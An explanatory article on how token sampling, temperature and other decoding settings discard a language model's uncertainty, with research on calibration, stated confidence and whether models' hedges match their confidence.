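# How sampling erases a language model's uncertainty, and what later turns inherit from it

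## What happens to a model's uncertainty when it picks a word?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Before each one, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A selection procedure then picks one token and adds it to the text. The text doesn't record how probable that token was compared with the alternatives. Researchers have studied what becomes of that information, and what happens when later text builds on a token whose selection was little better than a coin toss.

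### The generation loop

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, breaks text generation into steps. The model takes in the transcript, which is all the visible text so far, including its own output. It uses the transcript to compute a raw score for each token in its fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one, known as the next-token distribution. The software picks a token, appends it to the transcript and runs the model again. Engineers call this autoregressive generation because the model's output becomes its input at the next step (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026).

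Suppose somebody asks for a short biography of Ruta Halme, an invented cellist, and the answer has got as far as "Halme was born in". The model gives 1961 a probability of 0.40, 1962 a probability of 0.35 and 1963 a probability of 0.25. (Real systems often split a year into two or more tokens; treating it as one keeps the arithmetic simple.)

Sampling means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities. The computer generates a number between 0 and 1. Anything below 0.40 gives 1961, anything from there up to 0.75 gives 1962, and the rest gives 1963. If the number is 0.31, the token "1961" joins the transcript, and the model starts on its next token with "Halme was born in 1961" as input. *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure as discarding the distribution at this point and passing on only the sampled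 token. The new input therefore contains neither the other two years nor the 0.40 probability of 1961.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The formula is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, summed over all the options, and it gives zero when one option has all the probability. The distribution over Halme's three years has an entropy of about 1.56 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three options. For a famous musician, the model might put 0.99 on 1961 and split the remaining 0.01 between the other two years, which gives about 0.09 bits, yet both biographies contain the same four digits. *ARES* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, states formally that entropy is a property of the distribution and not of the token drawn from it. A programmer can log the probabilities as the model runs, but the log isn't part of the transcript, and ordinary generation doesn't use it.

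In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Each reply is a bare date that gives no sign of a problem, and the spread is visible only across repeated attempts.

Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, describe text generation as a tree. Each branch is a possible next token with its probability, and a finished answer is one path through the tree. In one example, a prompt has two possible opening words, each with a probability of 0.49. Measuring uncertainty only along the path that begins with one word misses everything that could have followed the other. The whole tree is too large to inspect. Hydari and Iqbal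 calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of twenty tokens.

### Greedy decoding and temperature

Decoding settings are the rules for picking a token. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most likely token. A user who asks about Halme a hundred times therefore gets 1961 every time and may reasonably conclude that the model knows the year, even though the model gives 1961 a probability below 50%.

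In practice, greedy output is not perfectly repeatable. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation mainly to server load. Load changes how many requests are batched together, which changes the order of additions and therefore the rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports similar effects from changing the number or type of processors. Rounding can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied, but it would rarely overturn a lead of 0.40 to 0.35, so this variation is a poor guide to how uncertain the model is.

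Temperature is a number, T, that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. The software divides every raw score zᵢ by T, so the probability of token i becomes exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). This has the same effect as raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so Halme's probabilities become 0.16, 0.1225 and 0.0625, which rescale to about 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18. At T = 2 they flatten to about 0.37, 0.34 and 0.29. At T = 0.1 the year 1961 has a probability of 0.79, and as T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Most software treats a setting of exactly 0 as greedy decoding.

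Other settings cut off unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.7, the software would keep 1961 and 1962 and rescale their probabilities to 0.53 and 0.47. The year 1963 could never appear, even though the model gave it a one-in-four chance. Hedges such as "probably" are tokens too, so the same rules apply to them.

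*On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that temperature doesn't alter the model's knowledge, only how the decoding procedure explores the distribution. I think this is compatible with Herbold and Lemmerich's claim that, for anyone analysing uncertainty, a new temperature effectively means a different language model.

The model's raw scores are the same at every temperature, but someone who estimates its uncertainty by counting sampled answers will find 1961 in 46% of samples at T = 0.5 and 40% at T = 1.

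### Doubt about a fact and freedom of wording

A model's next-word distribution can be spread out for reasons other than doubt about a fact. The first word of a bedtime story, for example, has high entropy, but no fact depends on it. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues distinguish three reasons for a spread in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024). The probability may be split between claims the model could make next, such as a person's graduation year or their field of study, between wordings, such as "art" or "painting", or between competing versions of the same fact, such as several graduation years. Only the last kind of spread bears on whether the text is true.

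"Halme was born in" could continue with a place as well as a year. Suppose the model gives 0.50 to "Turku" and divides the other half among the years in the same proportions as before: 0.20 for 1961, 0.175 for 1962 and 0.125 for 1963. The next-word entropy rises from 1.56 to 1.78 bits and the probability of 1961 halves, but the uncertainty about her birth year does not change.

Fadeeva and colleagues correct for this with claim-conditioned probability. They add up the probabilities of all candidates that mean the same as the chosen word, then divide by the total for all candidates that make the same type of claim. For 1961 that is 0.20 / 0.50, or 0.40 again. To sort the candidates, they swap each one into the sentence and have a second model compare the result with the original. A candidate counts as having the same meaning if the new sentence follows from the original, counts as a rival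 fact if the new sentence contradicts it, and is otherwise left out. On biographies generated by seven models in four languages, the measure detected false claims better than plain probability or entropy did. Its weakness is the sorting, because a mistake by the second model puts a candidate in the wrong group.

### Putting a number on confidence

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) collects 27 methods for estimating a model's confidence and sorts them into three families.

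Token-level confidence is computed from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. For Halme it is 0.40. When an answer has several tokens, there are different ways to combine their probabilities. If the software splits the year into "19" at 0.98 and "61" at 0.41, multiplying gives 0.40 again. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the geometric mean, which gives 0.63.

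Consistency-based confidence is the share of repeated samples that agree on an answer. Ten samples at T = 1 would give 1961 four times on average, but with so few samples, 1962 will quite often appear more times. Under greedy decoding, all ten samples agree, so the method reports 100% confidence however uncertain the model was.

Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states in its text, as a number or in words. Measuring it requires no access to the probabilities and no repeated runs, and it is the only one of these measures that usually appears in the transcript. But a statement like "90% sure" is itself a string of generated tokens, and nothing in the loop ensures that it matches the 0.40.

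### Calibration

These numbers are worth preserving only if they are calibrated, meaning that the model's confidence matches how often its answers are right. In an example from *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025), a model makes ten predictions at a confidence of 0.7. It is calibrated if seven are right and miscalibrated if only four are. Testing calibration requires many questions, so Halme's birth year alone cannot show whether 0.40 was the right figure.

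The usual summary is expected calibration error, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) helped to establish and which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) still describes as the measure that scientific papers commonly report. An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

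ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of answers and |Bₘ| is the number in bin m. For example, a model might answer 100 birth-year questions, 40 with a confidence of 0.40 and 60 with a confidence of 0.90. It gets 16 of the first 40 right, so the gap is zero. It gets 45 of the other 60 right, an accuracy of 0.75 and a gap of 0.15. The error is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. The model is perfectly calibrated on the first 40 questions, but 24 of those answers are false. If the transcript gives only the years, a reader can't tell these 40 answers from the 60 more reliable ones.

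A low calibration error can be misleading. In Pavlovic's example, a classifier is shown seven cats, two dogs and a toad, and answers "cat" every time with 0.7 confidence. Its calibration error is zero, even though it hasn't learned to tell the animals apart. The score also changes with the number of bins, and it ignores every probability except the top one.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured calibration in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question at T = 1, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, even the smallest ones. Many models with further training as assistants were not well calibrated,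 and most of those were overconfident. Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration on mathematics problems.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training objective. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on a set of questions and right on 60% of them. It would predict text better if it shifted some probability away from the answers it rated most likely, so training on text should remove the mismatch wherever the correction is easy to learn. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for preferred or correct outputs, which does not push it to make this correction. Kalai and colleagues point to the same contrast in OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The 0.40 in a commercial assistant may therefore be inaccurate even before a word is picked. These results come from models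 released by 2025 and don't establish how well calibrated the strongest models of late 2026 are.

Even an imperfect probability of 0.40 is more informative than a bare "1961". The model could have kept some of that information in the text by writing "around 1961" or "probably 1961". Even when the text loses it, the model may not, because it computes later tokens from both the visible words and stored numbers from its earlier computations (the KV cache). Some of those numbers were computed before it picked a year.

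## Do a model's words show how sure it is?

"Probably 1961" is more useful than "1961" only if the model tends to write "probably" when its confidence is low and leave it out when it is high. Researchers check this by comparing a model's wording with other measures of its confidence. They also test how well each measure separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Three measures on the same questions

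*The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) compared verbalized, consistency-based and token-level confidence on 2,000 factual questions. It tested Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, all open assistants with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

To get verbalized confidence, they asked each model to rate its chance of being right from 0 to 100. For consistency, they generated one greedy answer and ten sampled ones, had a second model group the answers by meaning, and took the share of samples that fell in the greedy answer's group. For token-level confidence, they looked only at the first token of the greedy answer with any content, skipping openings such as "Answer:". Their formula is

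φ = 1 − H / log K

where H is the entropy over the K = 100 most likely tokens at that position. For Halme's three years this gives 1 − 1.56/6.64, or about 0.77, and for the famous musician about 0.99. The 0.77 is not an estimate that 1961 is right, since the model gives that year only 0.40. The score is useful for ranking answers from more to less doubtful.

A common test of such a ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Gabriel and Wang's averages were:

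| Measure | Cost per question | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | One generation | 0.700 |
| Agreement among samples, word for word | Eleven generations | 0.791 |
| Agreement among samples, by meaning | Eleven generations and a second model | 0.793 |
| First-token confidence | One generation and access to probabilities | 0.820 |

First-token confidence beat agreement by meaning by a statistically significant margin in only three of the six combinations of model and question set, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two measures as matching. Combining them raised AUROC by only 0.021 on average, which suggests they pick up much of the same uncertainty.

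Samples are grouped by meaning because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Suppose ten samples contain "1961" three times, "She was born in 1961" three times and "1962" four times. Word-for-word matching puts agreement with "1961" at 30%, but grouping by meaning puts it at 60%. Semantic entropy, another common measure, adds up the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing, then measures how spread out the probability is across the groups. Grouping made almost no difference in Gabriel and Wang's test, where the answers were short, but longer answers rarely match word for word even when they agree.

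The ranking of the measures is less clear in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), which tested OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini on 50 difficult science questions. Agreement among samples correlated most strongly with correctness, at 0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence. But stated confidence was the best measure for choosing which answers to keep, and with so few questions all the differences were within the margin of error.

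Stated confidence can also fail almost completely. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Google's small Gemma 3 4B model gave a rating at the top of its scale on 97.7% of questions and was right on 57.2%. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.554, where 0.5 is chance. The entropy of its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.701.

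Even at the better AUROC scores, right and wrong answers overlap a lot in confidence. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, put typical AUROCs at 0.70 to 0.85 across methods, models and realistic factual questions. They simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time, with almost perfectly calibrated confidence and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, it would also have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28% of them. They argue that a model should therefore give the uncertain answers and express its doubt in the wording.

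### Scoring hedges against confidence

Faithful uncertainty is their term for hedging that matches the model's own confidence, whether or not the answer is right. The method for measuring it comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*

An evaluator begins by splitting a response into assertions. "Halme is a cellist. She was born in 1961." contains two.

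Each assertion then gets a decisiveness score, which is the probability a reader would give that the assertion is true, judging only by its wording. A plain statement scores about 1. A prompt in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sets the hedge "almost certain" at 0.92, "probably" at 0.69, "about even" at 0.51 and "unlikely" at 0.21.

To measure the model's confidence, the evaluator asks the question another 20 times and counts the answers that don't contradict the assertion. "I think 1961" and "August 1961" both count as agreement. If 8 of the 20 agree on Halme's year and 12 give a different one, confidence is 0.40. The final score is one minus the average gap:

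faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose all 20 answers agree that Halme is a cellist. The gap for that assertion is zero and the gap for the plainly stated year is 0.60, so the response scores 0.70. Writing "probably 1961" reduces the second gap to 0.29 and raises the score to about 0.86. The calculation doesn't use her real birth year.

Yona and colleagues used Google's Gemini Ultra to judge both decisiveness and contradictions. On 100 examples, its confidence scores had a 0.97 correlation with scores based on the researchers' labels.

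A plain average of these scores would favour models that are confident most of the time. A model that never hedges would get a score equal to its average confidence, which could be 0.9 on easy questions. Conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG, corrects for this by sorting answers into ten confidence bands and giving each band equal weight. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.5, which Yona and colleagues treat as the baseline for hedging unrelated to confidence.

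A score above the 0.5 baseline doesn't prove that a model's hedges follow its confidence. A model that worded every answer as a 50% guess would be off by 0.25 on average across the bands and would score 0.75, even though its wording never changed. So it helps to look at the correlation as well.

The 2024 experiments covered three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When simply told to answer, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 and never hedged, even where repeated samples disagreed. Asking models to hedge when uncertain raised Gemini Ultra's score to 0.70 on one of the two question sets, and adding examples raised GPT-4's to 0.63. Most other scores stayed below 0.60. Even in the best cases, decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence, because models also hedged answers they gave consistently.

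In May 2026, Yona and colleagues reported that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, but didn't name the models. They interpret these scores to mean that wording is only weakly aligned with confidence. Models that reason before answering may express their confidence better, and developers can train models to state it.

### Does each hedge have a stable meaning?

A model could score badly on this test and still hedge consistently. It might write "perhaps" where most people would write "almost certainly", and a reader who learned its habits could still tell how sure it was. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models hedge consistently, using 11 datasets and 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

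The researchers told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence over all the sentences containing it, again measuring confidence by agreement among samples. If "perhaps" has a stable meaning, its average should be about the same on new questions.

Within one dataset it was fairly stable, with an average error on new questions of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages to a different dataset, errors rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, with GPT-5's rising from 0.11 to 0.26. For several models the averages were also higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, so the same hedge tended to go with higher confidence on easier material.

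The models' average confidence also differed little from one hedge to another. The standard deviation of these averages, divided by their mean, was 0.16 for GPT-5 and 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the averages for Gemini's hedges had a mean of 0.80, for example, their standard deviation would be only about 0.06. Yet the models' confidence in individual answers generally ranged from 0 to 1.

For most models, the ranking of hedges seemed consistent across datasets. But Liu and Cohan had counted "no hedge" as one of the options, and when they removed it, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for the open model Qwen3-32B. The small Qwen3-1.7B was an exception and stayed at 0.78. So for most of these models, whether there is a hedge is more informative than which hedge it is.

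Telling a model that it has a keen awareness of its own uncertainty did not help with this. The hedges moved closer together in all four models Liu and Cohan tested.

### Why models answer plainly

Part of the explanation is how developers grade models. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that guessing is then always the better policy. A guess of 1961 earns 0.40 points on average, rather than zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might still rate that answer below a fair one containing a false claim.

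They propose telling the model a confidence threshold, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If p is the probability of being right, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, so guessing Halme's year scores 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 on average, and "I don't know" is the better reply. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued against accuracy-based grading again in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

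This argument about incentives doesn't show how much grading changes a model's behaviour. Some direct evidence comes from training, where developers often use the same kind of score. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a common form of reinforcement learning in which a correct final answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, but notes that the reward functions behind frontier reasoning models are undocumented. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added a reward for "I don't know" and found that changing its size directly shifted the balance between accuracy and false answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

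This kind of grading helps explain why models guess, but it is a weaker explanation for why they don't hedge, because a grader who checks only the year would give "probably 1961" the same point as "1961".

The wording itself matters more when developers train on human preferences. They typically use a separate model, called a reward model, to score answers by what people are likely to prefer, then train the assistant to produce high-scoring answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. A good reward model should prefer a hedged wrong answer to a plain wrong one, but all five significantly preferred the plain one. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one also fell, by 22.6% on average.

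Training an assistant against such scores would reward it for dropping hedges, even appropriate ones. Fein and colleagues measured only the reward models, not the assistants trained with them, and commercial developers may use different reward models. They also reduced the bias in all five reward models by removing the direction in each model's internal numbers that corresponds to hedging.

The 2023 finding about GPT-4 is the best-known early sign that post-training harms calibration, though it provides little evidence about wording or about today's models. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, cites newer work in which reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

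Post-training may not be the only cause. According to Yona and colleagues, base models rarely express doubt either, because so much of the text they learn from sounds authoritative.

### Is token-level confidence the true one?

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested whether a model's token probabilities are a fixed quantity. People assume this when they treat the probabilities as what the model really "believes" and its words as an unreliable report of them. The tests covered five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions, for a total of 20 combinations.

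They first asked each model for its best guess and the probability that it was correct. They then placed that same answer after different prompts, without changing the question or the model, and read off the probability of the answer's tokens each time.

When the answer followed the bare question, its token-level confidence averaged 0.149 and had an AUROC of 0.568, not much better than chance. When the answer followed the prompt that had originally produced it, the average was 0.732 and the AUROC 0.757. Verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so the prompt determined which measure looked better. The ranking clearly reversed in 8 of the 20 combinations, and the shift also appeared in larger models with up to 72 billion parameters.

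Part of this is probably because the model can word the same answer in many ways. After a bare question, an assistant might begin "Ruta Halme was born in", so a reply that opens with "1961" has a low probability even if the model would give that year every time. Kim and Kang's results fit this explanation, because most of the change in AUROC appeared once the prompt asked for only a short guess.

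Token-level confidence was not well calibrated under either prompt. On average, it was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question and above accuracy in all 20 with the original prompt. Kim and Kang recommend measuring token-level confidence under the prompt the system will use.

The confidence the model stated was unstable too. When Kim and Kang supplied an answer and let the model write only the probability, it gave the usual form of a correct answer 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form, but gave a correct answer only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong one.

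Confidence measured by the consistency of a model's sampled answers depends on temperature, so it isn't a neutral standard either. When researchers call a hedge faithful, they mean it matches one particular measure of confidence, usually consistency across repeated samples at a chosen temperature.

### Certain and wrong

Some of a model's errors show no measurable uncertainty. The model may have learned something false, but this can also happen when it is able to give the right answer.

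Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such cases in open models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it consistently gave the correct answer under greedy decoding and sampling. They then asked the same question in slightly different settings. In one, the user wrote in a childlike voice about a school project. Another described two students taking a hard test and included spelling mistakes. They kept the cases where the model now answered wrongly and measured its certainty by the probability of the first token, that token's lead over the runner-up, and semantic entropy.

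For each measure, the researchers chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors fell on the certain side of the threshold. The researchers had deliberately provoked these errors, so the percentages don't show how often a model is certain but wrong in ordinary use.

When certainty was measured by first-token probability, the errors Llama made with high certainty in the two settings overlapped by 27% on one dataset, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen errors, which suggests that they weren't random noise. Post-training seemed to make the problem worse. In one test, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the errors from the version trained to follow instructions had a probability of at least 0.9.

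In a follow-up, *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) checked whether the models really had the knowledge. They altered the models' internal numbers during generation to steer them towards true answers, which should work only if the model already holds the right answer. Steering removed up to 22% of the errors on facts the models had previously answered correctly, but less than 8% on facts they had consistently got wrong. The models were highly certain in 9% to 43% of the errors they made despite having the knowledge.

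Measures of uncertainty have little chance of catching these cases, which may become a larger share of the remaining errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) points out that as models learn to say "I don't know" more often, most of the errors they still make are confident ones.

Better hedging wouldn't help with consistent errors either. If a model gives the same wrong year in all 20 samples and states it plainly, its faithfulness score is a perfect 1. Yona and colleagues call confident errors "honest mistakes" and say that only expanding a model's knowledge can fix them. That doesn't quite fit the errors in Simhi and colleagues' experiments, because the models had already correctly answered a plainer version of the question. Rewording the question might expose such an error even when repeating the same prompt would not.

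## Do decoding settings remove hedges?

The hedging test from Yona and colleagues (2024) scores answers produced by greedy decoding. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) calls this choice standard but arbitrary. Greedy decoding takes only the most likely token at each step, so a model could give a hedge a high probability on every question and still never produce one.

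Suppose a model is about to say when Halme was born. It gives 0.6 to "Halme", which begins the plain answer "Halme was born in 1961", and 0.4 to "I", which begins "I think Halme was born in 1961". Greedy decoding never hedges. Ordinary sampling hedges in 40% of runs. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities to 0.16 and 0.36, so the hedge appears in 0.16/0.52, or about 31% of runs. If the hedge has the 0.6 instead, the same rules work in its favour:

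| Decoding setting | Runs with a hedge, if it has probability 0.4 | Runs with a hedge, if it has probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 31% | 69% |
| Temperature 0.6 | 34% | 66% |
| Temperature 1 | 40% | 60% |
| Temperature 2 | 45% | 55% |

According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), providers usually suggest temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, partly because lower temperatures can trap a model in repetitive loops. In that range, the probability of the hedge in the example falls by at most six percentage points.

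Greedy decoding can make hedges more or less informative. If a model gives a hedge a probability of 0.1 on familiar questions and 0.45 on obscure ones, sampling produces more hedges on the obscure ones, while greedy decoding produces none. If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.6, greedy decoding hedges every obscure answer and no familiar one, so its hedges distinguish obscure questions from familiar ones better than sampling does.

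A model also has many ways to hedge. It might give the plain opening a probability of 0.40 and split the rest among three hedged openings, with 0.22 for "I", 0.20 for "Probably" and 0.18 for "Perhaps". Sampling then produces a hedge 60% of the time, but greedy decoding picks the plain opening because no single hedge is more likely. Top-k sampling with k = 2 keeps only the plain opening and "I", which cuts the hedging rate to 35%. Top-p sampling removes rare hedges entirely. If p is 0.9 and the plain opening has a probability of 0.92, it reaches the threshold alone, and a hedge at 0.08 is never sampled.

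### Hedging before or after the claim

In "I think Halme was born in 1961", the model picks the hedge before the year, so the same "I think" can come before 1961, which has a probability of 0.40, or 1963, which has 0.25. In "Halme was born in 1961, though I'm not certain", the model can use the year in choosing the hedge, but it has already written a plain statement, and if it picks a full stop after the year, the sentence expresses no doubt.

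*CALIBER* (2026) draws the same distinction for confidence stated as a number. Before answering, a model can only estimate its chance of getting the question right, but afterwards it can judge the particular answer it gave. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence stated before and after answering on 1,800 samples per subject area. Confidence stated afterwards was better calibrated in nearly all settings, usually by a modest amount, with the largest gains in mathematics.

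A hedge that comes first can still match the claim if the model then chooses a claim to fit it. Eikema and colleagues use "somewhat doubtful" for confidence between 0.3 and 0.4 and "unlikely" for 0.2 to 0.3. A model could begin "It is somewhat doubtful that" with probability 0.75, then pick 1961 with probability 0.53 and 1962 with probability 0.47. Otherwise, it could begin "It is unlikely that" and pick 1963. The three years would keep their original probabilities of about 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and each would get a suitable hedge.

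Eikema and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from small open models, measured how far the answers agreed, added matching hedges and trained the models on the result. One model's samples used "unlikely" for the claim that Bryan Elsley directed the film *Two of Us* and "almost impossible" for the claim that Roger Michell did. On the cMFG scale, where 0.5 means that hedges are unrelated to confidence, OLMo2 13B rose from 0.52 to 0.78 with hedges woven into the sentence and to 0.73 with a separate phrase at the end. The woven hedges also sound more natural, which may make them easier to learn, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hedge's position.

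### What happens when researchers change the settings

Eikema and colleagues also varied the decoding rule for the OLMo2 model with woven hedges. Its score for how well hedges matched confidence was 0.78 under greedy decoding, 0.76 under plain sampling and 0.80 under top-p sampling with p at 0.7, so the rule made little difference after this training. It might affect an ordinary assistant differently, since an ordinary assistant has weaker habits of hedging.

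Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, measured abstention, a stronger expression of doubt. They gave models true-or-false logic questions with "Unknown" as a third option, although every question had a definite answer. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the share of "Unknown" replies by at most 7.4 percentage points in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Olmo 3 7B.

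The small effect makes sense if one option had most of the probability on most questions. In a separate test on three commercial models, 66% of the questions answered "Unknown" got that answer again in all three reruns. An option with a probability of 0.95 appears in 95% of samples at T = 1 and in all greedy answers, so temperature can do little to change how often it appears. But "Unknown" was a poor sign of doubt in this experiment. When Ling and colleagues replaced it with "Triangular", models chose that almost as often, and when the third option was removed, models answered about 66% of the abandoned questions correctly.

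A model's stated confidence can also stay much the same as temperature changes. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) asked an 8-billion-parameter model 296 forecasting questions, ten times each at ten temperatures. As the temperature rose, agreement among the forecasts fell from 66% to 30%. Stated confidence stayed near 50% and accuracy near 37% up to a temperature of about 1.6. It was partly reasonable for confidence to hold steady, since accuracy did too, but confidence was too high throughout.

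Greedy decoding made one coding agent less likely to commit to an answer. *Scrouting* (NS, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search a software project for the files behind a bug and then report them. The model produced a report on 21.3% of tasks under greedy decoding and 71.8% at a temperature of 0.9. The reports at the higher temperature were somewhat worse, listing 43% of the relevant files on average instead of 52%.

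Repeated choices could have a similar effect on hedges, although failing to report isn't the same as expressing doubt. If an answer contains ten claims and the model gives a hedge a probability of 0.1 at each, sampling produces at least one hedge in 65% of answers and greedy decoding produces none. A direct test would count the hedges in an ordinary assistant's answers at several decoding settings, which none of these four experiments did.

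### Accuracy and calibration

Greedy decoding has an advantage when a question gets only one answer. If Halme's probabilities are calibrated, always choosing the most likely year is right on 40% of such questions, while sampling is right on 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25², or 34.5%.

Results on questions about images fit this reasoning. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) found that the small Qwen2.5-VL 3B model hallucinated in 34% of answers with greedy decoding, 36% with top-p sampling and 42% with top-k. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) nevertheless lists greedy and low-temperature decoding among the causes of hallucination, arguing that they reinforce associations from training and that early errors under greedy decoding spread to later text. Errors from sampling can spread in the same way, so the second argument doesn't favour either method.

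The best temperature for calibration depends on the model and on how researchers measure confidence. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) tested models that grade other models' answers and found that most had the highest calibration error at temperature 0 and the lowest near 0.7. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), which used clinical questions, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 changed little, except that DeepSeek-R1-70B became less accurate and less well calibrated. According to *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), post-training can put nearly all the probability on one answer, and a higher temperature then can't restore calibration.

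The decoding rule also affects how well token probabilities flag bad outputs. *Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) compared nine non-random decoding rules on older open models. On its scale, a score of 100 means that uncertainty identifies the worst outputs as well as a ranking by actual quality would. For a version of Llama 3 8B, greedy decoding averaged 23.6 and contrastive search, which discourages repetition, averaged 24.0. Beam search, which keeps several partial answers and returns the one with the highest overall probability, averaged 14.0.

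### Voting and best-of-n

Majority voting samples many answers and returns the most common one. With a thousand samples, 1961 would win about 97% of the time, even though 60% of the samples give a different answer. Voting also compares only the final answers, so "probably 1961" and "1961" count as the same vote.

Voting over several samples often improves accuracy. In *Cautious Next Token Prediction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), voting over 40 samples raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 41.5% to 56.0% on a set of mathematics problems. But the software usually discards the vote count, which is the consistency-based confidence, and this can lose useful information. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that agreement among samples was the most reliable confidence measure for free-text answers from models that describe another model's internal numbers in words.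 The best sampling temperature ranged from 1.0 to 2.0 depending on the model, so a reported count such as "400 of 1,000" should include the temperature.

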